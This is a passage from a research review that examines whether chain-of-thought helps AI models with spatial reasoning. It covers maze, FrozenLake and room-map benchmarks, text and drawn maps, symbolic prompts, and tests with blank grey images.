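The fourth task bears most directly on spatial reasoning, and there CoT made no reliable difference. It comes from a 1999 experiment by Schwartz and Black. A picture shows two rectangular cups of different sizes, one of them holding water. The question is how much water to put in the other cup so that, when both tilt, the water reaches the two rims at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the cups than when they reason in words. Liu, Geng and colleagues made 100 versions with four options each:

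| Model | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 38% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 42% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35% | 36% |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 39% | 31% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but with 100 questions, two scores near 40% have to differ by roughly 14 points to reach significance. The test could easily have missed a loss of 3 or 4 points like the ones in Kancheti's study. The models were also not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so CoT had little room to lower their scores.

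Liu, Geng and colleagues suggest that people gain from imagining the tilt because they have experience of moving real cups, and that models have no comparable experience. If that's right, the result is consistent with the view but doesn't support it, because words can't displace a mental simulation that the model never runs.

The cup problem also has a short written solution. When a cup of width $w$ is at least half full and the water stands a distance $g$ below the rim, the water reaches the rim at a tilt of $\theta$, where

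$$\tan\theta = \frac{2g}{w}$$

Two cups spill at the same angle when $g/w$, the gap between the water and the rim divided by the cup's width, is the same for both. If the first cup is 4 cm wide with water 2 cm below the rim, an 8 cm cup needs its water 4 cm below the rim. Step-by-step text works well for this problem, provided the model can measure the widths and heights in the picture.

### A model that draws its steps

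A better test would compare reasoning in words with reasoning in pictures on the same problems, which requires a model that can do both. Li, Wu and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, built one and called the method Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought. They started from Anole-7B, a small open model that can produce text and images in a single output. Like similar models, it represents an image as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, or codebook, and generates those tokens one at a time, as it does with words.

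The model draws a picture $v_i$ after each written step $z_i$, so the next step depends on the pictures as well as on the question $x$ and the earlier text:

$$z_{i+1} \sim P(z \mid x, z_1, v_1, \dots, z_i, v_i)$$

For training, the researchers generated thousands of solved problems with a correct picture after every move. They also changed the way training penalises errors in the pictures. The standard penalty depends only on how much probability the model gives the correct image token, so a nearly identical patch of image counts as just as wrong as a completely different one. They added a second penalty,

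$$\mathcal{L}_D = \sum_i S_{t_i} \cdot P(t_i)$$

where $P(t_i)$ is the model's probability for each codebook entry at position $i$ and $S_{t_i}$ lists how far each entry is, visually, from the correct one. A near miss now costs little and a wild one costs a lot.

All three tasks give the model a picture of a grid and a complete list of moves, and the model must predict the outcome. In Maze, it predicts which of four lettered cells the path ends on. In MiniBehavior, an agent has to pick up a printer, put it on a table and switch it on, and the model predicts whether this works and, if not, what goes wrong. In FrozenLake, an elf crosses a frozen lake, and the model predicts whether the elf reaches the gift, falls into a hole or stops short.

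Li, Wu and colleagues trained a separate copy of Anole-7B for each way of answering, so these are results for trained behaviour and not for prompts. One copy answers directly. Another writes the coordinates of everything in the picture and then updates the agent's position after each move. A third updates the position but skips the list of what is where. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training | Maze | MiniBehavior | FrozenLake |
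|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 71.7 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Verbal CoT with a written layout | 97.9 | 98.1 | 61.5 |
| Verbal CoT without the layout | 70.2 | 60.0 | 59.7 |
| Text steps, with pictures seen only in training | 86.8 | 84.1 | 64.6 |
| Drawn steps | 93.0 | 95.1 | 85.6 |
| Drawn steps without the second penalty | 74.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |

The paper presents this as a case for drawing, and on FrozenLake the drawn steps beat verbal CoT by 24 points. But verbal CoT with a layout did better than drawing on the other two tasks, by about 5 points on Maze and 3 on MiniBehavior. Each task had well over a thousand test questions, so those margins are too big to be chance.

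The drawings also have to be accurate. Without the second penalty, the share of Maze moves that the model drew correctly fell from 93% to 64%. Answer accuracy dropped to about the level of direct answering on Maze and MiniBehavior, and to 5 points below that level on FrozenLake.

Maze is easier than its name suggests because every move in the list is legal, so the model can ignore the walls. It only has to keep count of the moves and read the letter on the last cell. A high score is evidence that the model can keep track of moves, but little evidence that it can find a route.

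### Text, or transcription into text

Li, Wu and colleagues found that 90.8% of verbal CoT's mistakes on FrozenLake came from wrong coordinates for the holes. The model began by listing the holes incorrectly and then reasoned from that list. They found no errors of this kind on the other two tasks.

Verbal CoT got about 38.5% of the FrozenLake questions wrong. If 90.8% of those errors come from misplaced holes, other errors affect only 3.5% of the questions. With a correct list of holes, the same model might therefore have scored up to 96%, well above the 85.6% for drawn steps and close to its own scores on the other tasks. The score could have been lower, because some chains with misplaced holes may have contained a second mistake. Still, this suggests that the model misread the picture but then reasoned correctly in words.

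The results by grid size point the same way:

| FrozenLake grid | Objects, on average | Direct | Verbal CoT with layout | Drawn steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 4.7 | 82.6 | 94.0 | 86.2 |
| 4×4 | 5.5 | 80.4 | 72.3 | 84.0 |
| 5×5 | 7.5 | 74.7 | 50.0 | 83.8 |
| 6×6 | 10.2 | 75.3 | 39.1 | 88.8 |

On the smallest lake, verbal CoT was the best of the three. On the largest, it scored below 44%, the accuracy that always giving the most common answer would achieve over the whole test set. But a bigger grid alone reduces accuracy only slightly. Maze covers the same range of sizes but always has five things to locate, and verbal CoT's accuracy fell only from 100% on 3×3 mazes to 96.9% on 6×6.

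The number of objects doesn't fully explain the collapse either. If the model located each object independently and equally well on every lake, its 94% score on the smallest would imply about 98.7% accuracy per object, and so about 87% on the largest. It scored 39%, so it must have located each object less reliably as the lake filled up. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness that might explain this. Models that take images mix up which features belong to which object when they describe several at once, and do so more often when the objects look alike. The holes in FrozenLake all look much the same. The cartoon style may also matter, since the other two tasks use plain symbols, and the FrozenLake study doesn't separate the effect of the style from that of the similar-looking holes.

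Defenders of the view can fairly reply that nobody can reason in words about a picture without first putting it into words, so in practice a transcription problem is a problem with words. Drawing avoids transcription, because the model copies the scene and moves the elf without naming a row or column. Direct answering avoids it too, which may be why it beat verbal CoT on FrozenLake by 16 points. The version trained to skip the written layout did worse than direct answering on all three tasks, which also fits, because it wrote down where the agent was but still had to find that spot in the picture.

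But giving the model the correct coordinates for FrozenLake would help distinguish the two versions. Verbal CoT should still do badly if text itself is the obstacle, but the failure should disappear if the obstacle is transcription. Li, Wu and colleagues didn't run that test. The closest evidence is that Gemini-2.5-Flash scored much higher on mazes when it had the connections as a list. A transcription problem should also shrink as models get better at reading images, and Anole-7B was a small model even at the time.

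Li, Wu and colleagues also gave their model's drawings to GPT-4o. GPT-4o had no special training on the tasks, and after each of its written steps it received a picture of the result. Compared with its own CoT, its accuracy rose from 73.9% to 85.6% on Maze, from 46.8% to 64.4% on MiniBehavior and from 46.6% to 80.2% on FrozenLake. (The paper says the gain was over 15% on every task, but on Maze it was about 12 points.)

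This sounds like good evidence for pictures, but the drawings came from a model trained on these exact tasks, and each one showed where the agent had ended up. GPT-4o therefore received the outcome of every move as well as a new medium. A fair control would be to give it the same positions in text. (Later studies compare drawn steps with written maps more carefully.)

The drawings also contain errors. Verbal CoT, drawn steps or both got the right answer on 92.5% of the FrozenLake questions, so verbal CoT solved nearly half of the problems on which drawing failed. Li, Wu and colleagues report that the model often tried to redraw irrelevant details, such as the ice's background pattern, and missed the change it was supposed to make.

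### When images get in the way

People have a similar difficulty with irrelevant detail. Knauff and Johnson-Laird (2003), in *Reasoning and the Visual-Impedance Hypothesis*, summarise experiments, first published in 2002, in which mental pictures slowed reasoning. They distinguish a visual image from a spatial model. If the hat is above the cup and the cup is above the plate, a person can work out that the hat is above the plate from their vertical order alone, without knowing what the hat looks like. But "the hat is dirtier than the cup" brings to mind a dirty hat and a less dirty cup, and most of that image is irrelevant to the inference.

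In one experiment, 24 people judged 32 inferences of this kind, all of them about the same few animals. An example is that the dog is cleaner than the cat and the ape is dirtier than the cat, so is the dog cleaner than the ape? Only the type of relation varied. These were the average times for correct answers:

| Type of relation | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, hard to picture | further north | 3.5 s |
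| Spatial and easy to picture | above | 3.7 s |
| Neither | smarter | 3.8 s |
| Easy to picture, not spatial | cleaner | 4.5 s |

Only the last group differed reliably from the others in speed. Accuracy was about the same throughout, 74% overall, so the pictures slowed people down without causing more errors. When 12 volunteers solved these problems in a brain scanner, all four types of relation activated parietal areas, which other studies link to processing location. Only the easily pictured relations, such as "cleaner", also activated part of the visual cortex. *The impact of mental images on reasoning* found the same slowdown in people with ordinary mental imagery. The slowdown may be smaller in people with aphantasia, who have little or no mental imagery, but those results were inconclusive.

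These experiments undermine the step from "people don't reason well about space in words" to "models need pictures". An abstract spatial arrangement seems to be what helps people, and they can form one without seeing anything. For example, readers who learn a town from a written description do about as well on questions about it as people who studied a map. The experiments don't show that drawing would hurt a model on a maze, because they used relations for which the visual detail was irrelevant, whereas the walls in a picture of a maze are essential to solving it.

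A list of coordinates, updated after every move, can represent a spatial arrangement in text. Using such a list, Anole-7B scored about 98% on two of the three grid tasks. Faces and cluttered photographs are harder to reduce to a list because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. The case against words is stronger for these images, and the best evidence is a face-recognition test on models from 2024.

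## The view that the chain keeps no explicit spatial state

Another explanation is that text can represent a layout, but an ordinary chain of thought usually leaves out the spatial state that each move produces. It names moves, such as "go right, then down", but rarely records the current cell, the walls around it or the cells already visited. The model has to work out that state again before every step, and if it makes a mistake, the next move starts from the wrong place. People who hold this view expect a chain to do much better once it includes a running record, such as a map or a list of positions, even in plain text. The survey of spatial reasoning by Liu and colleagues treats such methods as a family separate from CoT prompting. Its examples are maps, logical programs and scene graphs, which list objects and the relations between them.

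### Losing track in a 3×3 maze

Suppose a chain for the 3×3 maze used earlier reads "right, right, down, towards the goal". The start is the only position that the text gives. To find out where it has got to, the model has to add up the moves as (row, column) steps:

$$(0,0) + (0,1) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,2)$$

It then has to look up which sides of (1,2) are open. If it skips that, it is likely to carry on down, through the wall above the goal. A text map redrawn after the third move looks like this, with `*` for the route so far and `@` for the current cell:

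```
S****
.#.#*
.#.#@
.#.##
.#..G
```

A reader can see the wall under the `@`, and also the untried opening below (0,1), two moves back.

Redrawing the map helps a language model less than it seems to, because it updates the position without making the lookup any easier. The wall is still six characters after the `@` in the string. A line such as "at (1,2), exits: (0,2) only, visited: (0,0), (0,1), (0,2)" records the same state and keeps the relevant facts together. The claim that chains lack a spatial state doesn't depend on the form of the record, but its best-known test used drawn maps.

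### A map after every step

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Mind's Eye of LLMs*, introduced a method called Visualization-of-Thought. It replaces "Let's think step by step" with the instruction "Visualize the state after each reasoning step", and gives no worked examples. In ordinary CoT, the model $p_\theta$ samples each step $z_i$ from the question $x$ and the earlier steps:

$$z_i \sim p_\theta(z_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})$$

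With the new prompt, the model draws a text map $v_i$ after each step, and then takes the next step with all the maps so far in view:

$$v_i \sim p_\theta(v_i \mid \text{prompt}, x, z_1, \dots, z_i, v_1, \dots, v_{i-1})$$
$$z_{i+1} \sim p_\theta(z_{i+1} \mid \text{prompt}, x, z_1, \dots, z_i, v_1, \dots, v_i)$$

(Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought, the later method that trains a model to draw pictures, has the same structure.) In the maze, $z_3$ would be "down", $v_3$ the map above, and $z_4$ the move the model chooses using that map. No outside program checks the maps, so a wrong map can cause errors in later steps just as a wrong sentence can.

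Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on three kinds of task. In natural-language navigation, the text describes nine landmarks on a 3×3 square and a walk between them, and the model names the landmark where the walk ends. In visual navigation, the model is given an emoji map of a winding corridor and either plans the whole route or predicts the next move partway along. In tiling, it picks which of two orientations of a piece fits into a partly filled rectangle.

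| GPT-4 prompt | Whole route | Next move | Tiling | Natural-language navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 9.5 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| CoT, with maps forbidden | 10.3 | 48.5 | 47.0 | 35.5 |
| A map after every step | 14.7 | 55.3 | 63.9 | 59.0 |

Maps gave the best score on every task. All the gains are statistically significant except the gain over CoT in natural-language navigation, which is 10 questions out of 200.

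GPT-4 often drew maps under the ordinary CoT prompt, except when planning whole routes, so the CoT condition already mixed chains with and without maps. Telling GPT-4 not to visualize lowered its score by 18.5 points on natural-language navigation but made almost no difference to route planning, where it hadn't been drawing maps. This is good evidence that the maps helped GPT-4, though the instruction may also have discouraged other useful steps.

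The timing of the map also matters. When Wu and colleagues dropped the word "reasoning" from their prompt, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer before drawing its maps.

The scores were still low. GPT-4 completed 73 of 496 routes with maps and 47 with CoT, under lenient scoring that skipped any illegal move and carried on with the rest of the route. The corridors also have no branches, which makes the task much easier than finding a way through a maze.

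### Wrong maps and right answers

Wu and colleagues also checked the last map in each reply. Only 26% in visual navigation and 24% in tiling matched the true state. About half broke a basic rule, such as having overlapping pieces or a route through an obstacle. When the map was correct, GPT-4 got the answer right 65% of the time in navigation and 77% in tiling.

If these figures cover all the next-move and tiling questions, the overall scores imply that GPT-4 was right about 52% of the time in navigation and 60% in tiling when its map was wrong. A solver who couldn't see the layout could get about half the answers right on either task. Tiling has two options, and the corridor route always turns left or right at a corner, so anyone who noticed this could guess half the next moves correctly. By this estimate, GPT-4 got 13 to 17 more answers right per hundred when its map was correct. Some of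 that difference must come from easy questions, on which GPT-4 would draw a correct map and also answer correctly without one.

The 65% is a problem for the simplest version of the view. Even with a correct map showing the current position, GPT-4 got about a third of the next moves wrong, though a person could find them at a glance. In those cases, it had trouble reading a state that was already written down.

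One of their tests removed the need for a map altogether. The landmarks lie on a ring of 12, and every instruction is a number of steps clockwise or anticlockwise. Fifteen steps clockwise and three back is

$$(15 - 3) \bmod 12 = 0$$

which is the starting point. CoT scored 52.5% here and maps 49.5%, a difference of 6 questions in 200 that could easily be chance. The result fits the view if "state" means any record that the next step needs. On a ring, that record is a single number, and an ordinary chain writes it down as part of the sum.

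The method's benefit also varied by model. Llama 3 70B completed 5.9% of routes with maps and 2.6% with CoT. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B showed no reliable gain, and both completed almost no routes under either prompt.

### Maps of rooms

If models fail because they draw bad maps, giving them a good one should help. Yang and colleagues tried this on VSI-Bench, their benchmark of questions about videos of rooms. They used questions about relative distance, such as which of four objects is closest to the sofa. They told Gemini 1.5 Pro to place the objects named in a question on a 10×10 grid, as a list of coordinates, and then to answer from that list. They call the result a cognitive map, a term from psychology for a person's mental layout of a place.

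Gemini scored 46% without a map, 56% with its own map and 66% with the true map. On a finer 20×20 grid, it scored 54% with its own map and 78% with the true one. All these scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the test had only 50 questions. If so, the 10-point gain from Gemini's own map is only five questions and could easily be chance. The 32-point gain from the finer true map is 16 questions, which is unlikely to be chance.

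Even with the true map, the model got 22% of the questions wrong, partly because the questions ask about the distance between the nearest points of two objects and the map gives only their centres. The benchmark also allows the answer options to differ by as little as 15 cm, much less than one square of the grid in an ordinary room. This may be why the finer grid did so much better. The gain from a true map also combines two effects, because the map supplies a written state and corrects anything the model misread in the video.

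Gemini's own maps were accurate only at short range. For neighbouring objects, the distance on the map was within one square of the truth 64% of the time. This fell to around 30% for objects about half the grid apart, and to zero for objects at opposite ends of the room. Yang and colleagues describe this as a set of local models rather than a single global one. A smaller open model, LLaVA-Video-7B, drew worse maps, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 32% when it used them, while its larger version's rose from 36% to 42%. These changes amount to four and three questions if the test was the same size.

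Later studies have used many more questions, and they find little benefit from a map the model makes itself. *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares several prompts on all 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench. On relative distance, the map prompt raised accuracy from 62.5% to 63.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 40.1% to 41.4% for MiMo-VL, a 7B model, but lowered it from 43.4% to 39.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Gemini 3 Pro's gain of about one point compares with a 10-point gain for an older Gemini in 2024.

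The map prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's average over all question types from 52.6 to 59.7, but two prompts without maps did about as well. Tree-of-thoughts scored 58.9, and least-to-most prompting, which breaks a question into simpler ones, scored 59.5. Plain CoT scored 53.7. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from working through the question in a more organised way, with or without a map.

The same study proposes a more detailed written record, in which the model fixes a coordinate system to the room, using a wall or a large piece of furniture as its axis. The model logs the camera's position and direction over time and lists every object separately, with estimated coordinates in metres and a note of what is nearby. This prompt had the highest average score for all three models, beating the plain map by 0.4 points on Gemini 3 Pro, 3.9 on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 4.6 on MiMo-VL. On a second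 benchmark, where an agent explores a scene and answers as it goes, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 59.2 to 60.4, while the plain map gave no improvement.

Results on panoramic photographs are also mixed. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Ready for Omnidirectional Spatial Reasoning?* (2025), all eight models tested counted objects better, by 2% to 15%, after making a map, but seven of the eight got worse at judging relative direction, the task a map ought to help with most.

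Giving a model the true map doesn't always help either. *ViSRA* (Mou, He and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the true cognitive map along with the video on 779 VSI-Bench questions, and the model's scores fell on six question types, including relative direction. This contradicts the 2024 result with Gemini 1.5 Pro, most likely because Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a far smaller model.

Reading a direction off a list of coordinates takes some arithmetic. Suppose the map places someone at (2,2), facing a stove at (2,6), and the question is where the fridge at (5,4) is. The facing vector is $\mathbf{f} = (0,4)$ and the vector to the fridge is $\mathbf{t} = (3,2)$. Then

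$$\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{t} = f_x t_x + f_y t_y = 8, \qquad f_x t_y - f_y t_x = -12$$

A positive first number means the fridge is in front, and a negative second number means it is on the right. *Map2Thought* (2026) trains a model on these calculations, written out step by step by a program that reads the map. Mou and colleagues' system instead calls programs that find the objects, reconstruct the room in three dimensions and compute distances and directions. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on relative direction from 39.6% to 71.7%. A small model can evidently benefit from a spatial record when it doesn't have to do the geometry itself.

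### Maps and symbols for problems in text

A missing record should be easier to isolate when the whole problem is in text. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* tests this on 1,000 descriptions of up to eight items in relation to one another ("the lamp is to the upper left of the box"). Each model answered from the description alone, then after drawing its own text map, and then with the true map added to the description:

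| Model | Description only | Draws a map first | True map added | Relations drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.7 | 55.5 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.7 | 66.9 | 78.4 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 66.6 | 83.7 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.8 | 82.3 | 90.1 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8 | 83.8 | 92.8 | 50.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.3 | 91.9 | 97.0 | 42.8 |

Having the models draw a map first lowered every model's score, though the losses for the best three are individually small enough to be chance. Giving them the true map raised every score. The models also read maps much better than they drew them. GPT-4.1 got 72.5% of the relations right when describing a given map, but only 53.6% when drawing a map from a description.

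To test whether better drawing would fix the problem, the researchers trained Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples. The model learned to draw about 65% of the relations correctly, and its accuracy from the description alone rose from 75.0% to 82.2%. But when it drew a map before answering, it scored 79.1%, lower than when it didn't draw. The training therefore improved something inside the model, while writing the map down still didn't help. This is a difficulty for the theory that chain-of-thought fails because it keeps no written record of the layout.

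An older idea is to keep the record in symbols. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Symbol Prompting for Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the spatial phrases in ordinary CoT worked examples with symbols. "Brick A is on top of brick B, and brick B is on top of brick C" becomes something like "A/B/C". This version is shorter and lists the bricks in their physical order, so the chain contains the layout of the stack.

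In Brick World, the paper's main test, the model must work out which bricks to pick up, and in what order, to reach a given one. The paper's headline gain for GPT-3.5 is 60.8 percentage points, from 31.8% to 92.6%, but this compares a symbol prompt with five examples to CoT with none. CoT with five examples scored 75.1%, so the like-for-like gain is 17.5 points. On a navigation task, the gain was 21.3 points, from 53.6% to 74.9%. On SpaRTUN, which has many more kinds of spatial relation, it was only 2.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.8 for GPT-4. The smaller Llama 2 models often did no better with symbols than with words.

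Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026) retested the symbol prompt on newer models in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*. GPT-5.1 scored 70.0% on SpaRTUN from the plain text and 71.2% with symbols, a difference of about seven questions. On the harder questions, which ask for every relation between two objects, symbols lowered its score from 63.7% to 59.4% and Qwen3-32B's from 48.8% to 43.9%. Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest of the three, gained about 8 points on these questions. Symbols seem to have helped GPT-3.5 on stacks of bricks, but they do little for a strong recent model.

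Rajpal and colleagues got far larger gains from a different method. The model first extracts the relations from the story, and then a Python program places the objects on a grid and hands the grid back to the model. They tested this on StepGame, where a question such as "where is G relative to N?" requires a chain of one to ten relations. These are GPT-5.1's scores, with 125 questions for each chain length:

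| Chain length | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | All lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story in plain text | 99 | 92 | 86 | 71 | 61 | 58 | 74.3 |
| List of extracted relations | 100 | 93 | 72 | 55 | 49 | 39 | 64.5 |
| Grid built by the program | 92 | 92 | 85 | 88 | 85 | 84 | 88.1 |
| Prompt that explores several lines of reasoning | 98 | 95 | 91 | 89 | 77 | 70 | 86.0 |

With plain text, accuracy falls steadily as the chain gets longer, as expected if the model has to carry a position through every link. With the grid, accuracy hardly falls after the second link. This is the clearest support for the view in any recent study. The list of relations is a useful control because it gives the same facts in a tidy form without positions, and it did worse than the plain-text story. The gain therefore comes from having the positions worked out. A list of coordinates, which also gives positions,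 did almost as well as the grid, at 87.2%.

But the program computed the positions, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.1 could keep such a record by itself. The last row of the table suggests that it nearly can. A purely verbal prompt asking it to explore several lines of reasoning scored 86.0%, close enough to the grid's score that the difference could be due to chance, although the verbal prompt did worse than the grid on the longest chains. The same prompt barely helped Qwen3-32B, which scored 67.0% from plain text, 68.0% with the verbal prompt and 84.6% with a grid.

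### Whether later steps use what earlier ones wrote

A written record helps only if the model uses it, and the map-drawing study found some evidence that models often don't. When a model produced both a map and an answer in one reply, the two agreed about as often whichever came first. For Qwen3-30B, they agreed 46.3% of the time with the map first and 46.1% with the answer first. If the model were reading its answer off the map, the order should have made a difference.

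Li and colleagues, who also compared the maze formats, tested reuse more directly. They gave each model a maze as an adjacency list and asked four true-or-false questions about it in a single prompt. Each question asks whether one cell is closer to a second cell than to a third, counting steps through the maze, and the fourth question is the same as the first. They used 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9. To see whether a model had redone its work, they measured how much of the wording of its first explanation turned up again, in the same order, in its fourth. A score of 1 means identical wording. The accuracies below are averages over the five sizes:

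| Model | First time asked | Asked again | Shared wording, 5×5 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 81% | 89% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 77% | 0.89 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 49% | 49% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 54% | 78% | 0.27 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models treat each question as a separate problem. This fits Gemini and GPT-5-mini, which wrote nearly the same working twice. Gemini ran a complete breadth-first search both times. But Claude and DeepSeek gave a much shorter reply the second time, and Claude sometimes said it was relying on its earlier analysis.

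In the table, DeepSeek's accuracy rises from 54% to 78% when the question is repeated. The prompt asks for "True" or "False" followed by an explanation, so the first time the model has to answer before it has written any working, and 54% is close to what guessing would give. By the second time, the distances are already in the text above. If that explains the rise, DeepSeek was using a spatial record in words, without a map. Claude's accuracy was the same both times at every maze size, so it probably just repeated its first answer, right or wrong.

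GPT-5-mini did worse the second time, and almost all of the drop came from the two largest sizes. On 9×9 mazes, its accuracy fell from 70% on the first question to 54%, 44% and 42% on the next three. Repeating long calculations may have used up the space for its reply, or it may have made more mistakes as the text grew.

A second test examined whether models can build an answer from earlier ones. The first question was whether the maze's top-left corner is closer to the centre than to the top-right corner, and the second was the same kind of question about the bottom-right corner. The third was whether the top-right corner is closer to the bottom-left corner than to the centre. The prompt told the model that it could reuse earlier work. Compared with the average for the first two questions, accuracy on the third was 2.6 points higher for Gemini and 1.6 higher for Claude, but 2.2 lower for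 GPT-5-mini and 2.4 lower for DeepSeek. All four differences are within noise for 250 mazes. Three of the four models never referred to an earlier result.

This test is weaker than it looks, because the last question needs the distances from the top-right corner to the bottom-left corner and to the centre, which neither earlier question asks for. A model that kept a perfect record of its answers would still have had to do most of the work again. GPT-5-mini's scores are also hard to interpret. On 9×9 mazes it got 4% of true-or-false questions right, far below chance, so most of its replies probably contained no usable answer.

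Agents that explore a place over many turns are a more natural test because they have much more to remember. *Thinking on Maps* (2025) compares ways of storing what an agent has seen as it moves around a map. Storing the route as a sequence of visited places gave a steady improvement over keeping only the dialogue, even though the dialogue presumably contained much the same information.

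## The view that written reasoning loses touch with the image

The explanations so far apply to layouts given as either text or pictures, but this one applies only to pictures. After a multimodal model has written a few hundred tokens about a photograph, it can write the next sentence from its own text without using the image again. Suppose a photograph shows a mug on the floor beside a desk. If the model writes that the mug is on the desk, because mugs usually are, it may go on to conclude that the mug is higher than the seat of the chair. The second claim follows from the first, but both are wrong. In this example the chain has lost its grounding, meaning that its claims no longer depend on what the image shows. *Remember-R1* (2026) calls this visual forgetting, and Kancheti and colleagues think something like it caused the losses they measured with CoT.

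People who hold this view expect models to answer confidently even when there is nothing to see. They also expect a false sentence in the chain of thought to change the answer even when the correct image is still in the input.

### Questions about a blank image

Kancheti and colleagues tested the first prediction by replacing every image in their thirteen benchmarks with a plain grey one of the same size and shape. They ran this test twice, once with the original answer options and once with an extra option, "Cannot determine from the image", which was then the right answer. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and eight reasoning models that use it as their backbone. These are the average accuracies in percent:

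| Model | Grey image, original options | Grey image, "cannot determine" added |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 38.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | 38.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CoT | 37.5 | 43.4 |
| Vision-G1 | 44.5 | 25.3 |
| GThinker | 44.2 | 5.6 |
| ViGoRL | 43.2 | 31.0 |
| ThinkLite | 42.5 | 36.0 |
| TreeVGR | 41.9 | 11.4 |
| VL-Rethinker | 41.3 | 47.7 |
| Vision-R1 | 41.2 | 7.3 |
| R1-Onevision | 28.1 | 11.2 |

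With the original options, seven of the eight reasoning models beat random guessing by 2 to 6 points, which is too much to be chance. They must be getting some answers from the wording of the questions and from general knowledge about where things tend to be. A person who had to guess would do the same, so this is only a fault if the guesses override what a real image shows, and tests with grey images can't show whether they do. On CV-Bench2D, GThinker got 54.9% of the questions right with grey images and the backbone only 29.1%, but with the real images they scored about the same, 77.4% and 77.2%.

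The backbone guessed no better with the CoT prompt (37.5%) than without it (38.6%). This part of the experiment therefore gives no sign that writing out steps pushes a model towards what is usually true. The advantage over guessing appears only in models trained to reason.

Adding a "cannot determine" option produced much larger differences. The backbone chose it 76.4% of the time when answering directly but 43.4% of the time with CoT, and GThinker chose it 5.6% of the time. One question asked where the cave was in relation to the trees. Given a uniform grey image, ViGoRL wrote that the cave entrance appeared to be at the bottom with the trees higher up, gave pixel coordinates for the entrance, and answered "below".

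ViGoRL's instructions may explain part of that reply. Its prompt requires coordinates in the reasoning steps and tells the model to pick the most relevant option if the answer is unclear. The prompt for OmniSpatial, one of the thirteen benchmarks, tells every model never to refuse or say that it lacks information. If Kancheti and colleagues kept these prompts for the grey images, they told some models not to give the answer they counted as correct.

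### Blindness or unwillingness to abstain

To choose "cannot determine", a model has to detect that the image is blank and then decline to answer. Training could make it stop declining without affecting how well it perceives images. Reinforcement learning for these models typically rewards a correct final answer and the right format. Unless the training data include questions that have no answer, declining never earns the reward for correctness, while a blind guess among four options earns it a quarter of the time, so the model learns to always give an answer.

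GThinker's results fit this objection well. It almost never abstained on grey images, yet it scored 62.5% on real ones, about the same as its backbone. If it rarely abstained because it failed to use images, its accuracy on real images should have fallen below the backbone's.

The objection is weaker for the backbone, because the weights were the same under both prompts, so training can't explain why CoT cut its abstentions from 76.4% to 43.4%. A likely reason is that once the model has written several sentences describing a scene, answering "cannot determine" would contradict its own text. That is the view's proposed mechanism, which makes this result the best evidence for the view in the grey-image tests. But the same prompt lowered the backbone's accuracy on real images by only 3 points, so most of the 33-point effect seems to disappear when the model has a real image.

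In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found further signs that noticing a problem and abstaining are separate. They gave reasoning models images with the crucial parts covered by a mosaic. The models expressed more doubt about what they were seeing but still rarely declined to answer.

### Attention to the image during a chain

The mosaic test was part of a wider study that Jin and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026. They compared CoT with direct answering on twelve tasks, half about perception and half about reasoning. They tested 22 models, 14 ordinary models and 8 reasoning models. CoT raised average scores by 6.1% in mathematics and 4.9% on questions about several images. It lowered them by 4.8% on counting objects and 4.6% on visual grounding, which means drawing a box around whatever a phrase such as "pink shirt" describes.

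One of Jin and colleagues' counting examples shows how a model can rely on its written reasoning instead of the image. The image contained nine items, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven vehicles, counted its list and answered seven. The mistake was an ordinary oversight, but once the model had made the list, its count depended only on the list. The twelve tasks included 200 spatial questions, but Jin and colleagues do not mention a gain or a loss on those among their main findings.

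To measure how often models return to the image, researchers cut each chain into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 label two kinds of remark. Visual reflection means doubting or rechecking what the image shows, as in "let me double-check the image", and verbal reflection means questioning the argument itself. Verbal reflection peaked around the middle of the chain, while visual reflection declined steadily from the start.

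These remarks are only text, so Jin and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that a transformer gives to earlier tokens when it produces a new one. The weights for each new token add up to 1. If $a_{n,j}$ is the weight on token $j$ when the model writes its $n$-th token, the share that goes to the image is

$$S_n = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{image}} a_{n,j}$$

In Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, this share fell as the chain of thought got longer, and the share going to the model's own reasoning rose.

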